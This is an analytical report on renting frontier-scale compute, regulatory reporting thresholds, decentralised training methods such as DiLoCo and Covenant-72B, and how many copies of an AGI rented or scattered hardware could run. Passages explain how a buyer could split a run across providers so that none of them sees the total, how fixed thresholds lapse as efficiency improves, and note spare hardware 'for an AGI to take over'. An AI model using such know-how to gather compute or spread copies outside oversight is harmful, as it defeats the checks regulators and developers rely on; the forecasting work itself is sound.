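The small run needs 390 chips, so one of Amazon's 512-chip blocks would have been enough, and a reseller might have as many. An order this size wouldn't affect prices much. The buyer might have to wait a few weeks or try several providers.

An order for 193,000 chips would affect everyone else in the short-term market. How much it raised the price would depend on the size of that market and on how readily other customers give up chips when rents rise. As a rough guide,

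percentage rise in price ≈ (share of the market ordered) ÷ (responsiveness of other customers).

Suppose that 5% of the world's stock, or 2 million H100-equivalents, is available on short contracts. The order would take nearly 10% of those chips. If other customers cut their use by 5% for every 10% rise in price, the rent has to rise by about 19% before they give up enough chips. If the short-term market has only 500,000 H100-equivalents, the order takes 39% of it and the rent has to rise by about 77%. Both market sizes and the customers' response to price are guesses. If they are roughly right, the buyer would pay noticeably more, but a rich company could still afford it.

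Rents in early 2026 suggest that there was little spare capacity. SemiAnalysis's estimate of the hourly rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from about $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March. Amazon raised the price of its short H200 reservations by about 15% in January. The H100 went on sale in 2022, and old chips normally get cheaper as better ones appear. The world's stock of AI computing also probably grew by nearly half between October and March, so demand must have grown even faster.

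A buyer cannot immediately get chips that other customers have reserved just by bidding more. A provider that broke a contract with OpenAI or Microsoft would face a lawsuit and lose a customer worth billions of dollars a year. The buyer would have to persuade an existing customer to sublet, and the customers with enough chips in one place are mostly AI developers. They would be reluctant to help a rival train a better model, although SpaceX did rent Colossus 1 to a competitor.

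New data centres are the other source, but the buyer would compete for them with customers who want to rent for longer. At $2.50 per chip per hour, renting out 193,000 chips brings in $1.2 billion over 100 days and $17 billion over four years. A provider that has borrowed money to build the site will usually prefer the four-year customer. The short-term buyer could offer a much higher hourly rate, or sign for four years and try to sublet the chips after the training run. If it signs for four years, it has to persuade the provider that it can pay $17 billion, even though renting the chips for the run alone would cost $1.2 billion at the usual rate.

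The chips must also be in one place, so the buyer could not combine hundreds of small offers. A single site with 193,000 H100s would be among the largest data centres in the world. The need for a single site is a bigger obstacle than the hourly price, so better methods for training across distant sites could change the answer.

A little-known buyer with enough money and a valid reason to rent seems to have about a 95% chance of getting 390 suitable H100s within a month. The chance of getting 39,000 well-connected ones within six months is perhaps 50%, and for 193,000 it is about 10%. An established laboratory would have better odds at every size. These figures are judgements, which should rise if providers begin to advertise whole data centres for a few months at a time or if a fall in demand for AI leaves large sites half empty, and fall if the leading laboratories buy up capacity even further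 ahead.

A large order would also be hard to hide, because the provider's engineers, its lenders and the customers it turned away would notice. Journalists have reported most of the biggest deals of the past two years.

### What the law requires

American cloud companies face no general duty to find out what their customers are training. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make them verify the identities of foreign customers. The department published a proposal three years later, which would also have required them to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, but it had not finalized the proposal by early 2026. Providers still check many customers, because American sanctions forbid them to serve certain people and they want to be sure of getting paid. A small customer who pays by card may face little more than a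 card check.

Export rules leave a similar gap. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company that rents such a chip in Malaysia never takes possession of it. The Commerce Department has generally not treated remote use as an export. In May 2025 the department warned that a provider may need a licence if it knows a customer based in China will train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The House of Representatives voted in January 2026 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department control remote access more broadly, but a bill must also pass the Senate to become law.

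Reporting duties depend on the size of the training run and fall on the developer, not on the company that owns the chips. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will, and must then assess and reduce the risks. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. Developers can avoid the law by keeping a model out of the European market.

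California's threshold is ten times higher. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers above the threshold must publish information about a new model when they release it and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties on large developers. President Biden ordered developers in 2023 to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

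A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would exceed both the European and the Californian thresholds, and one of 10^24 would exceed neither. A developer who trained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would have to notify the European Commission if they meant to offer it in Europe, but would have no obligations under California's SB 53. The thresholds stay fixed while methods improve. If the computing needed for a given result keeps falling sixfold a year, a model that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train today will take about 8 × 10^25 in a year, which is under California's threshold, and about 2 × 10^24 in three years, which is under Europe's.

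## Training one model on machines joined by the internet

A buyer who can't rent 39,000 chips in one building might still rent a few hundred in each of a hundred buildings and get about the same processing power. But to train one model, the scattered chips would have to keep exchanging updates to the model, and the internet is very slow for that.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Developers usually spread training over many chips by data parallelism. Each node (a computer, or a group of closely linked chips) holds its own copy of the model. One update takes four steps:

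1. Each node takes a different part of the next batch of text and tries to predict it.
2. From its errors, the node calculates a gradient, which lists the change to each parameter that would reduce the error.
3. The nodes exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every node applies the averaged change, so all the copies stay identical.

The third step is the slow one, because a gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters. Epoch AI worked out how long it would take to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, over home connections that upload at 60 megabits per second. With 32 bits per parameter and one transfer each way, a single exchange takes

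2 × 671 × 10^9 × 32 bits ÷ (60 × 10^6 bits per second) ≈ 716,000 seconds,

or about 8 days. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of about 63 million, which makes roughly 235,000 updates. The exchanges alone would therefore take about 5,000 years. Adding nodes would not help, since each would still have to send and receive a full gradient. To keep every exchange under ten minutes, the model could have no more than about 600 million parameters.

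### Synchronising less often

In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which nodes exchange data much less often. It has two loops. In the inner loop, node r starts from the shared parameters θ and trains alone for H steps on its own text, which takes it to θ_r. In the outer loop, each node calculates how far it has moved,

Δ_r = θ − θ_r,

and the nodes average these differences and update the shared parameters:

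θ_new = θ − α × (average of all Δ_r).

α sets the size of the outer step. If α is 1, the new shared model is the average of the nodes' models. DiLoCo also uses momentum in the outer loop, as the forum post *INTELLECT-1 Release* explains, so each outer step continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. Every node then starts again from θ_new.

Douillard and colleagues found that nodes could take up to 500 local training steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. In the DeepSeek example, exchanging once every 500 steps cuts the 5,000 years to about ten.

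### Sending fewer bits

Nodes can also shrink each message by rounding the numbers, for example from 32 bits to 8 or 4, or by sending only the largest changes. A node can store the small changes it leaves out and add them to later ones, so a small change that keeps recurring eventually becomes large enough to send. The startup Nous Research went further in its training network, Psyche, by sending only the sign of each number, plus or minus. Its *Democratizing AI* reports that this made messages more than three times smaller with almost no loss of useful information.

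The largest completed run to combine these ideas is Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters that the startup Covenant AI announced in March 2026. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how each node divided its changes into blocks of 4,096 and sent the 64 largest from each block. Every number sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so the average was

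64 × 14 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits per parameter,

or 146 times less than 32 bits. Nodes exchanged messages only once every 30 steps. Together, the two savings cut what each node had to upload by a factor of about 4,400.

In a later version called Streaming DiLoCo, nodes can also hide some of the remaining delay by sending one part of the model while they keep training.

### Splitting a model between nodes

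All these methods require every node to hold a whole copy of the model. Training can take 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the program stores running averages of past gradients as well as the parameter itself. At that rate, a model with 72 billion parameters needs about 1.2 terabytes. Each participant in Covenant-72B had to provide at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, which together have about 1.5 terabytes of memory. A server with eight B200s costs several hundred thousand dollars. At 16 bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would need about 11 of these servers at every node.

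Pipeline methods avoid this by giving each node only a few of the model's layers. A node runs its layers, sends the results to the node with the next layers, and later receives error signals back. In a model as wide as Covenant-72B, 8,192 numbers pass between layers for every token. At 16 bits each, and with error signals of the same size, this comes to about 262,000 bits per token, so a 60-megabit-per-second connection can handle about 230 tokens per second. Passing 1.1 trillion tokens through one such pipeline would take about 150 years.

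Pluralis Research, another startup, makes these messages up to 100 times smaller by restricting the results to combinations of a much smaller set of numbers. A 100-fold reduction would cut 150 years to a year and a half, and several pipelines could divide the text among them. Wider models also suit this method better, because doubling the width doubles the data that nodes must send but quadruples the arithmetic, so nodes spend a smaller share of their time waiting.

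### Reinforcement learning on scattered machines

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across distant machines. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Scattered nodes can generate the attempts while a smaller core of machines updates the model. The nodes have to download new parameters from time to time, but they send back only text. A node with a 100-megabit-per-second connection can download a 32-billion-parameter model in about 85 minutes. It does not need every new version, because models still learn well from attempts by a version two to five updates old.

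Prime Intellect, a startup that organises such runs, used this approach for INTELLECT-2 in 2025. More than 800 nodes generated the attempts used to improve QwQ-32B, an existing model, and did four times as much computing as the machines that updated it. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) report in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that INTELLECT-2 seems to perform worse than QwQ-32B, but they could not tell whether distributing the work was the cause. Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

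Reinforcement learning also needs a capable model to start with. A buyer could download one, but somebody would still have to do the pretraining to go beyond the models others have released.

### The cost of adding nodes

DiLoCo's nodes drift apart as they train alone, and averaging their models loses some of what each has learned. Epoch AI, drawing on experiments that Zachary Charles and colleagues published in 2025, reports that going from one node to eight harms performance as much as a 1.5-fold cut in computing. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, then for N nodes

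penalty ≈ N^0.195,

which gives about 6 for 10,000 nodes. That is a long extrapolation from eight nodes. It may be too pessimistic for large models, since Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo compared better with ordinary training as models grew.

We can use this formula to estimate what a buyer would pay for spreading a training run of 10^26 FLOP across multiple sites. At a single site, the run would take 39,000 H100s 100 days.

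| Separate sites | Penalty | H100s in total | H100s at each site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 39,000 | 39,000 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 59,000 | 7,300 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 96,000 | 960 |
| 10,000 | 6 | 235,000 | 23 |

At $2.50 an hour, using eight sites would raise the rent from about $230 million to $350 million, which is affordable for a buyer who cannot find one large site. The setup in the last row of the table would not work with DiLoCo alone. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of this size trains a model with about 900 billion parameters, and every site would need the memory of roughly 180 H100s to train it.

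Connections between rented data centres would probably be fast enough to train one model across them. A site with a 10-gigabit link could exchange 4-bit updates for a 900-billion-parameter model in about 12 minutes, and with DiLoCo it might need to do so only once an hour. The buyer is still much better off with a few large groups of machines than with thousands of small ones.

### What the largest runs achieved

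The table lists the main runs up to March 2026. The scores are from MMLU, a four-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, so guessing gets about 25%. The FLOP figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B are 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Run | Parameters and training text | FLOP | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion, 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 approved nodes with 112 H100s | 32.7% |
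| Pluralis's Protocol Model | 8 billion | 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 | Nodes that each held part of the model | Split a model's layers between nodes |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion, 1.2 trillion tokens | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants | 24.2% |
| INTELLECT-2 (Prime Intellect) | 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | Not published | More than 800 nodes | Apparently worse than its starting model |
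| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 72 billion, 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10^23 | At least 70 in all, at most 20 at a time | 67.1% |

Pluralis has also trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters on a network of volunteers.

Covenant-72B's nodes spent a much smaller share of their time synchronising than INTELLECT-1's, even though the model was seven times larger. INTELLECT-1 trained for 38 minutes at a time and then synchronised for about 8 minutes. Lidin and colleagues report that Covenant-72B's nodes trained for 20 minutes and then synchronised for 70 seconds.

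However, the 70 seconds do not fit the same paper's download limit of 500 megabits per second. At 0.22 bits per parameter, updates from 20 participants come to about 39 gigabytes, which would take more than ten minutes to download at that speed. The reported time fits 500 megabytes per second much better, and few homes have a connection that fast. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes the participants as anonymous people on home internet connections, but the servers they needed also suggest that most of the machines were in data centres. At 500 megabits per second, the nodes would still have spent about 60% of their time training, so the method would work, but less efficiently.

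Covenant-72B scored slightly higher on MMLU than Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text. This doesn't rule out a loss in performance from training over the internet, because Llama 2 came out in 2023 and better text had since made training far more efficient, as Patel and Han's experiments found. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark judged that people would have been pleased to use a model like Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it was a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

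The run was also small by commercial standards. Its 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP would take about 440,000 GPU-hours on H100s, or about $1.1 million at $2.50 an hour. One of Amazon's 512-chip blocks could finish it in a little over a month.

### The trillion-parameter run that did not arrive

Covenant AI ran its project on Bittensor, a network that pays participants in its own digital currency, TAO. Bittensor has many separate projects, called subnets. In April 2026 Covenant AI left, and Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves relaunched Covenant AI's subnet under the name Teutonic. Steeves promised a model with a trillion parameters, and BlockEden.xyz reported that the subnet had committed to training it in mid-to-late May.

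Instead, the subnet spent June to August on a model with 8.6 billion parameters. Each participant, whom Bittensor calls a miner, downloaded the current best model, trained it further alone rather than pooling machines with others, and submitted the result. A submission replaced the current best model if it predicted text clearly better. According to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the competition held 2,163 contests in 70 days, and the submission won 203.

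The winning model scored 75.3% on MMLU, well above Covenant-72B, with less than an eighth of the parameters. This is a good result for competition as a way to find better training methods, but weak evidence for pooling, because the network discarded more than 90% of the submissions and no miner could train a model too large for their own machines. The total computing used and the training texts are unknown, so we cannot tell how efficient the process was.

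TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* describes a plan to move from a model with 1 billion parameters to models with 10 billion, 100 billion and then a trillion. The 100-billion stage had barely begun in August. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes a model with 110 billion parameters, all still set to random values.

Other teams have shown that large models can run across the internet, but only in short demonstrations. Macrocosmos split a 100-billion-parameter model into 16 groups of layers, each on a single Nvidia A100, an older GPU. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the model trained at about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data centre. The demonstration used 48 A100s in five American data centres, according to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*. These chips would need more than eight years to train the model on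 20 tokens per parameter at the 30% of peak speed that Cruz reports.

Chutes, another Bittensor project, tried training a model with 176 billion parameters. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports that the run used four nodes. TAO Daily's *Bittensor Is About To Break Its Own AI Record Again* reports that it had completed about 140 steps, while a full run usually takes many thousands. These demonstrations are evidence that the software works, but neither produced a large trained model.

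### Unreliable nodes, cheating and pay

Home computers switch off and connections fail, so a network of strangers' machines has to keep working when some drop out. This is fairly easy with DiLoCo, because every node has a full copy of the model and the remaining nodes can average whatever updates arrive. Covenant-72B kept spare participants ready to replace any that dropped out. A pipeline is more fragile because losing a node can mean losing some of the model's layers, so several nodes need to hold the same layers.

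Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, tested how late and missing updates affect training, using a small model on a simulated network. When 86% of updates arrived in time, the model learned almost as well as when all of them did. Quality fell sharply when less than about 60% arrived in time. The organiser could raise the share by waiting longer, but the run then took nearly five times as long as it would have on a perfect network. A larger model might tolerate more or fewer missing updates.

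If a network pays for updates, strangers may also cheat by sending random numbers or copying another person's work. To detect this, Covenant-72B used Gauntlet, a system introduced in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025). A checking computer measures how much a participant's update reduces the model's error on a small sample of text. It does this for text the network assigned to the participant and for other text. If the update helps more with the other text, the participant probably didn't do the assigned work and gets a negative score. The system also scales down unusually large updates to limit the harm from any bad ones that get through.

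Checking updates and keeping spare participants wastes some work. In each round of Covenant-72B's training, an average of 24.4 participants sent updates and the system used those from 16.9 of them, so about 30% of the submitted work went unused.

Payment rules can also discourage sharing. An earlier Bittensor contest run by Macrocosmos gave the whole reward to the best model. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, found that this encouraged participants to hoard their models. Macrocosmos then switched to splitting one model among many participants. Teutonic went back to giving the whole reward to the current winner.

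The organisers may be less reliable than the machines. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, left Bittensor a month after announcing the record run. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reports that Dare called the promise that nobody controls the network a lie and accused Steeves of asserting authority over Covenant AI's subnets. BlockEden.xyz reports that Dare sold about $10 million of TAO and that its price fell by at least 20% within hours. The fall also reduced the value of the miners' pay. Other participants restarted the subnets from public code, but without the team that had trained Covenant-72B.

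A much larger training run would need thousands of owners to keep contributing their machines for months. Pooling is cheap only when those machines would otherwise stand idle. An owner with eight B200s can rent them out elsewhere for ordinary money, so a pooled network has to pay at least as much or offer a currency that owners expect to rise in value.

### Large companies linking their own sites

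A large company that trains one model in several of its own data centres has none of these problems with strangers, and it can buy much faster connections. The United States has a great deal of unused optical cable, known as "dark fibre". Kryś and colleagues note that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres, though neither company has disclosed how far apart the centres were.

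A single pair of modern optical fibres can carry 10 terabits per second. With that link between two sites, the exchange that took 8 days over a home connection takes about 4 seconds. All 235,000 exchanges would take 12 days, and the company could overlap much of that with training. Light takes about 20 milliseconds to travel 4,000 kilometres through fibre, so one round trip per update adds less than three hours to the whole run. The company can therefore synchronise after every step and avoid DiLoCo's penalty.

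The main reason to train one model across several sites is electricity. Epoch AI describes a design that splits a 10-gigawatt training run, which needs more power than any one place could easily supply, between ten one-gigawatt sites. Colossus 2 uses roughly a gigawatt and has about 1.16 million H100-equivalents. Ten sites with that much computing capacity could do about 3 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, about 30 times as much as GPT-6 Astra's training run.

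At that size, moving data becomes a problem even inside a data centre. To finish a larger run in the same time, a developer has to use more chips, and each chip then does less arithmetic between exchanges of data. In 2024 Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph estimated that in a three-month run, chips would start to lose a lot of time to these exchanges above about 10^28 FLOP. They estimated that a run above about 10^31 FLOP would be impossible even if the developer used the chips very inefficiently, because some steps have to wait for others and every transfer takes a minimum time. They noted that larger batches or models with fewer, wider layers could raise both limits.

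These ceilings are far above what strangers could assemble soon. Epoch AI concluded that pooled runs were limited more by the supply of machines than by bandwidth. Even a network with AI equipment worth as much as Bitcoin's mining equipment could supply only about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

### Whether pooled runs are catching up

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the largest runs overall had grown 5-fold a year. The decentralised runs were still about 1,000 times smaller. If both trends continued, they would catch up in about five and a half years, in mid-2031. Epoch AI doubted that the faster trend could last and predicted that decentralised runs would not catch up this decade.

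Growth has recently been much slower than 20-fold a year. Covenant-72B took about eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect had finished 15 months earlier. This is growth of about 5-fold a year, no faster than the frontier. If decentralised runs had grown 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B onwards, a run of about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP would have finished by December 2026. No later project came close to that. Astra took about 2,000 times as much computing as Covenant-72B, so the gap with the frontier seems to have widened.

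The earlier growth was easier because it started from almost no compute. Epoch AI's figures imply that the largest decentralised run in 2020 took about 10^18 FLOP, which one H100 can do in an hour. Going from one computer to a hundred servers was mostly a software problem, but the next hundredfold increase needs tens of thousands of expensive chips.

A shortage of machines or money can't fully explain the slowdown. The computing marketplace Gensyn reported the equivalent of more than 5,000 H100s when it opened its main network in April 2026, according to BlockEden.xyz. If all of them had worked on one model, they could have done about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that startups in this field had raised about $145 million, enough to rent more than 100 times the computing that Covenant-72B used.

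But someone with that much money has little reason to recruit strangers. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes an open research project that received donated computing from the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife, Lori. The model uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token, so training it on 18 trillion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. This one donation supplied about five times the computing used in the largest pooled run.

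Better methods are also unlikely to close the gap, since Google DeepMind and Meta have themselves published much of the research on decentralised training. Epoch AI's prediction for this decade therefore looks sound, although its 20-fold growth rate has not held up. Strangers' pooled machines seem to have about a 2% chance of matching the largest training run of the day before 2031, and perhaps a 15% chance of completing a run of 10^26 FLOP by then. Both figures should rise if a pooled run passes 10^25 FLOP in 2027.

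A buyer who rents a few large sites has much better prospects. A skilled team with eight sites of about 7,300 H100s each seems about 70% likely to be able to complete the equivalent of a 10^26 FLOP run, although nobody is known to have trained a language model with DiLoCo near that scale. Reporting duties fall on the developer, so none of the eight providers would have to work out the total. The buyer would need 50% more chips than at a single site, and all eight rentals would have to overlap in time. Even so, this option raises a little-known buyer's chance of getting enough chips for such a run within six months, from about 50% to perhaps 60%.

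## Running many copies of a trained model on rented machines

Scattered machines can run a trained AGI much more easily than they could have trained it. Copies working on separate jobs don't have to exchange anything with each other, and only text passes between a copy and its user. Sevilla assumed that users would accept no fewer than 35 tokens a second. At about four characters a token, a copy writing at that speed sends about 1,100 bits a second. A home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second could therefore carry the output of some 50,000 copies. The same connection would take eight days to exchange gradients once while training a model like DeepSeek-V3.

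Losing a machine also does less harm than it does in training. When an owner takes back spot capacity, a training run has to stop and restart, but a single copy can continue on another machine once that machine has processed the text of the job so far. Even for a long job of 128,000 tokens, that text is only about half a megabyte. A buyer can therefore combine small blocks of chips from many providers on short leases, the kind of capacity the rental market is best at supplying.

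### What still limits a scattered network

Each node needs enough memory for the whole model. Kimi K2.6, a downloadable Chinese model, has a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. A rented server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, so it can hold them. With household graphics cards of 8 gigabytes each, the model would have to be split across 63 homes, and every token would have to pass through all of them in order. If each hop took 30 milliseconds, a copy would need about 1.9 seconds per token. The network could work on many jobs at once, but each would run about 65 times slower than Sevilla's users would accept.

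Home computers are better suited to small models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were at most a year behind the frontier.

Large sites also run big models more cheaply. To write a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. One reading can serve many copies at once, but a home computer with one user gets only one token from it. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips can in theory read all of Kimi K2.6 in 0.87 milliseconds. By Sevilla's simplified calculation, adding users increases the rack's total output until there are about 870 users, or about 130 if their requests are 25,000 tokens long.

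Renting machines also creates a security risk, because a machine that runs a model has to hold its weights, and the machine's owner might copy them. Some recent accelerators can encrypt data while processing it, but a developer who has spent a billion dollars on training would probably still rather rent from a few large cloud companies than from thousands of strangers. Customers may have the same preference about who handles their documents. Copying isn't a concern for a model whose weights anyone can download, but a dishonest owner could still run a cheaper model in its place and keep the savings.

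### Why late software could mean many copies

How many copies could run at first depends partly on whether hardware or software had been holding AGI back. Shulman and Sandberg compared the two cases in their 2010 talk. If hardware is the obstacle, researchers will build the first human-level AI when the biggest machine they can afford is just able to run it. They will have little computing power left for more copies, and further growth has to wait for new chips. If software is the obstacle, chips keep improving after they are good enough to run a human-level AI, so whoever finds the method can immediately run many copies, or faster and larger versions.

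Sandberg's summary, *Why early singularities are softer*, concludes that it is hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth AI transition. He took seriously the possibility that software is the bottleneck, because hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. He suspected that the necessary ideas depend on one another, so 10,000 researchers working for a year probably can't match 1,000 working for ten.

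This comparison leaves out training, which for current models takes far more computing than running one copy does. A developer who was short of hardware until the last day of training would still have all the training machines. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, and generating one token takes about 2N. If training lasted T seconds, the same machines could generate

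6ND ÷ (T × 2N) = 3D ÷ T tokens per second.

The number of copies of a model that its training chips can run doesn't depend on the model's size, because compute per token grows in proportion to size in both training and inference. Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, in effect estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 10 trillion tokens in 115 days, or about 1 million tokens a second. Inference takes about a third as much compute per token as training, so the same chips could produce about 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each. The true number would be lower because chips usually reach a smaller share of their peak speed in inference than in training.

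According to AI Impacts, without an overhang, the first powerful AI would be so expensive to run that such systems would stay rare. This scenario now seems unlikely unless AGI needs an enormous amount of computing for each task.

### Bostrom's version and the trouble with the term

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the overhang part of a wider theory in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). As *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's notes on the book, summarises it,

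growth in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. An overhang lowers recalcitrance, because a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) imagined AIs copied across the world's computers until they outnumbered people, perhaps running thousands or millions of times faster than human minds.

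Members of the reading group were sceptical. One pointed out that if hardware is cheap and useful, a project would already be using a lot of it before its AI reached the human level. Another replied that weaker systems might be unable to use the extra hardware, but admitted that someone would then have to explain the sudden change. Developers have been buying chips as fast as they can, much as the first member expected. But most of the world's AI chips are still used for other work, so there is hardware left for an AGI to take over.

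Writers have since broadened the term to cover different quantities. *Computing Overhang*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki, applies it when new algorithms can use existing computing far more efficiently than earlier ones. Others say "compute overhang" when a developer could quickly make the largest training runs much bigger. In that sense there is in principle a large overhang today, whether or not anyone has an AGI to copy, because GPT-6 Astra's training would occupy about 1% of today's chips for 100 days.

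One LessWrong contributor asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got several answers. The most common was that the world already has enough hardware for human-level AI. The contributor thought this definition was useless, since very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods, and suggested that people avoid the term or define it every time. Below, "hardware overhang" has AI Impacts' meaning of spare hardware for running many copies of a finished AI.

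### Counting copies by the speed of a brain

The simplest estimate divides the world's computing power by the amount one mind needs. At the end of 2025, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running, with a combined peak of 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain was 10^15 FLOP/s, and his main method gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17. The last column assumes one developer has 12% of the present stock, which is within the 10% to 15% range that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* gives for OpenAI at the end of 2025.

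| FLOP/s per copy | 16 million H100s (end of 2025) | 40 million H100s (December 2026) | One developer with 12% of the 2026 stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 1.6 billion | 4 billion | 480 million |
| 10^15 | 16 million | 40 million | 4.8 million |
| 10^17 | 160,000 | 400,000 | 48,000 |

These numbers hold only if every chip runs at its peak speed and does nothing else. At 10% of peak, which is common for inference, they all fall tenfold. The uncertainty about how much computation the brain does is much larger than a factor of ten.

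### Counting copies by the speed of current models

Measurements of existing models don't depend on comparisons with the brain. Sevilla calculated how many tokens a second the world's newest Nvidia chips could have produced at the end of 2025 if they all ran Kimi K2.6. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing. He corrected their theoretical speeds using 111 test runs of an almost identical model.

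Estimating how many human workers a given output of tokens could replace requires a figure for how many tokens match an hour of human work. Davidson's estimate of 10 tokens a second was meant to cover a person's writing, speech and thought. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* also looked at software tasks, on which GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens to do an hour of human work, or 28 to 280 tokens per second of that work. Kimi K2.6 scores about as well as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's capability index, so it seems reasonable to combine its figures with GPT-5's.

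| Length of request (tokens) | Output tokens per second | Workers at 10 tokens per second | Workers at GPT-5's rate on software tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 2 billion | 72 to 720 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 600 million | 22 to 220 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 50 million | 1.8 to 18 million |

Long jobs matter most for AGI, and the table's bottom row is one-fortieth of its top row. A developer with 12% of the whole stock would have at most about 30% of the capacity in the table, or roughly 500,000 to 5 million workers on the longest jobs. Epoch AI's own median estimate for OpenAI in October 2025 was 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million.

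For the same company, the brain method gives only about 100,000 workers. The estimates differ because GPT-5, on tasks it can do, seems to use less computation than Carlsmith's central figure for a brain. It probably needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so at 28 to 280 tokens a second it does between 3 × 10^12 and 1.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s. An AGI may well be larger than GPT-5, or may have to generate far more tokens to get an answer right. If it needed 100 times as many tokens as GPT-5 for an hour's work, the number of workers would fall 100-fold.

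Li found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew only 2.6-fold. One reason is that the total speed at which AI chips can read their memory has grown 4.1-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's estimate.

Li and Bye (2026) made the newest estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They calculated how many accelerator chips the fast memory shipped from 2025 to 2027 could equip, and how many agents those chips could serve. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the result was 33 to 171 million agents running the best current models at once. In the 8 October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) gives an upper limit of nearly 2 billion for cheap models. Some of the chips will go into use late because data centres are not ready. But because agents can run around the clock, even 33 million would work as many hours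 a week as 139 million people working 40 hours each.

The AI 2027 forecast, from 2025, more aggressively predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company would be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power. All these figures are estimates of how much work the hardware could support, but current agents still can't do many jobs.

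### How far a valuable AGI could outbid other users

If only one developer has an AGI and it can outbid the cloud companies' other customers, its current share of computing capacity may not limit it for long. How far it could outbid them depends on how many chips each copy needs.

Epoch AI puts an hour of a software engineer's time at $50 to $100. If an H100 rents for $2.50 to $5 an hour, the developer could use 10 to 40 of them per copy before losing money on such work. A copy that needs 10^15 FLOP/s takes one H100 at peak speed, or ten at 10% of peak. The developer could pay at least ten times the usual rent if each copy needed one chip, which few other customers would match, or one to four times the usual rent if each needed ten. A copy that needed 100 chips would cost $250 to $500 an hour, so it would be worth running only for unusually valuable work.

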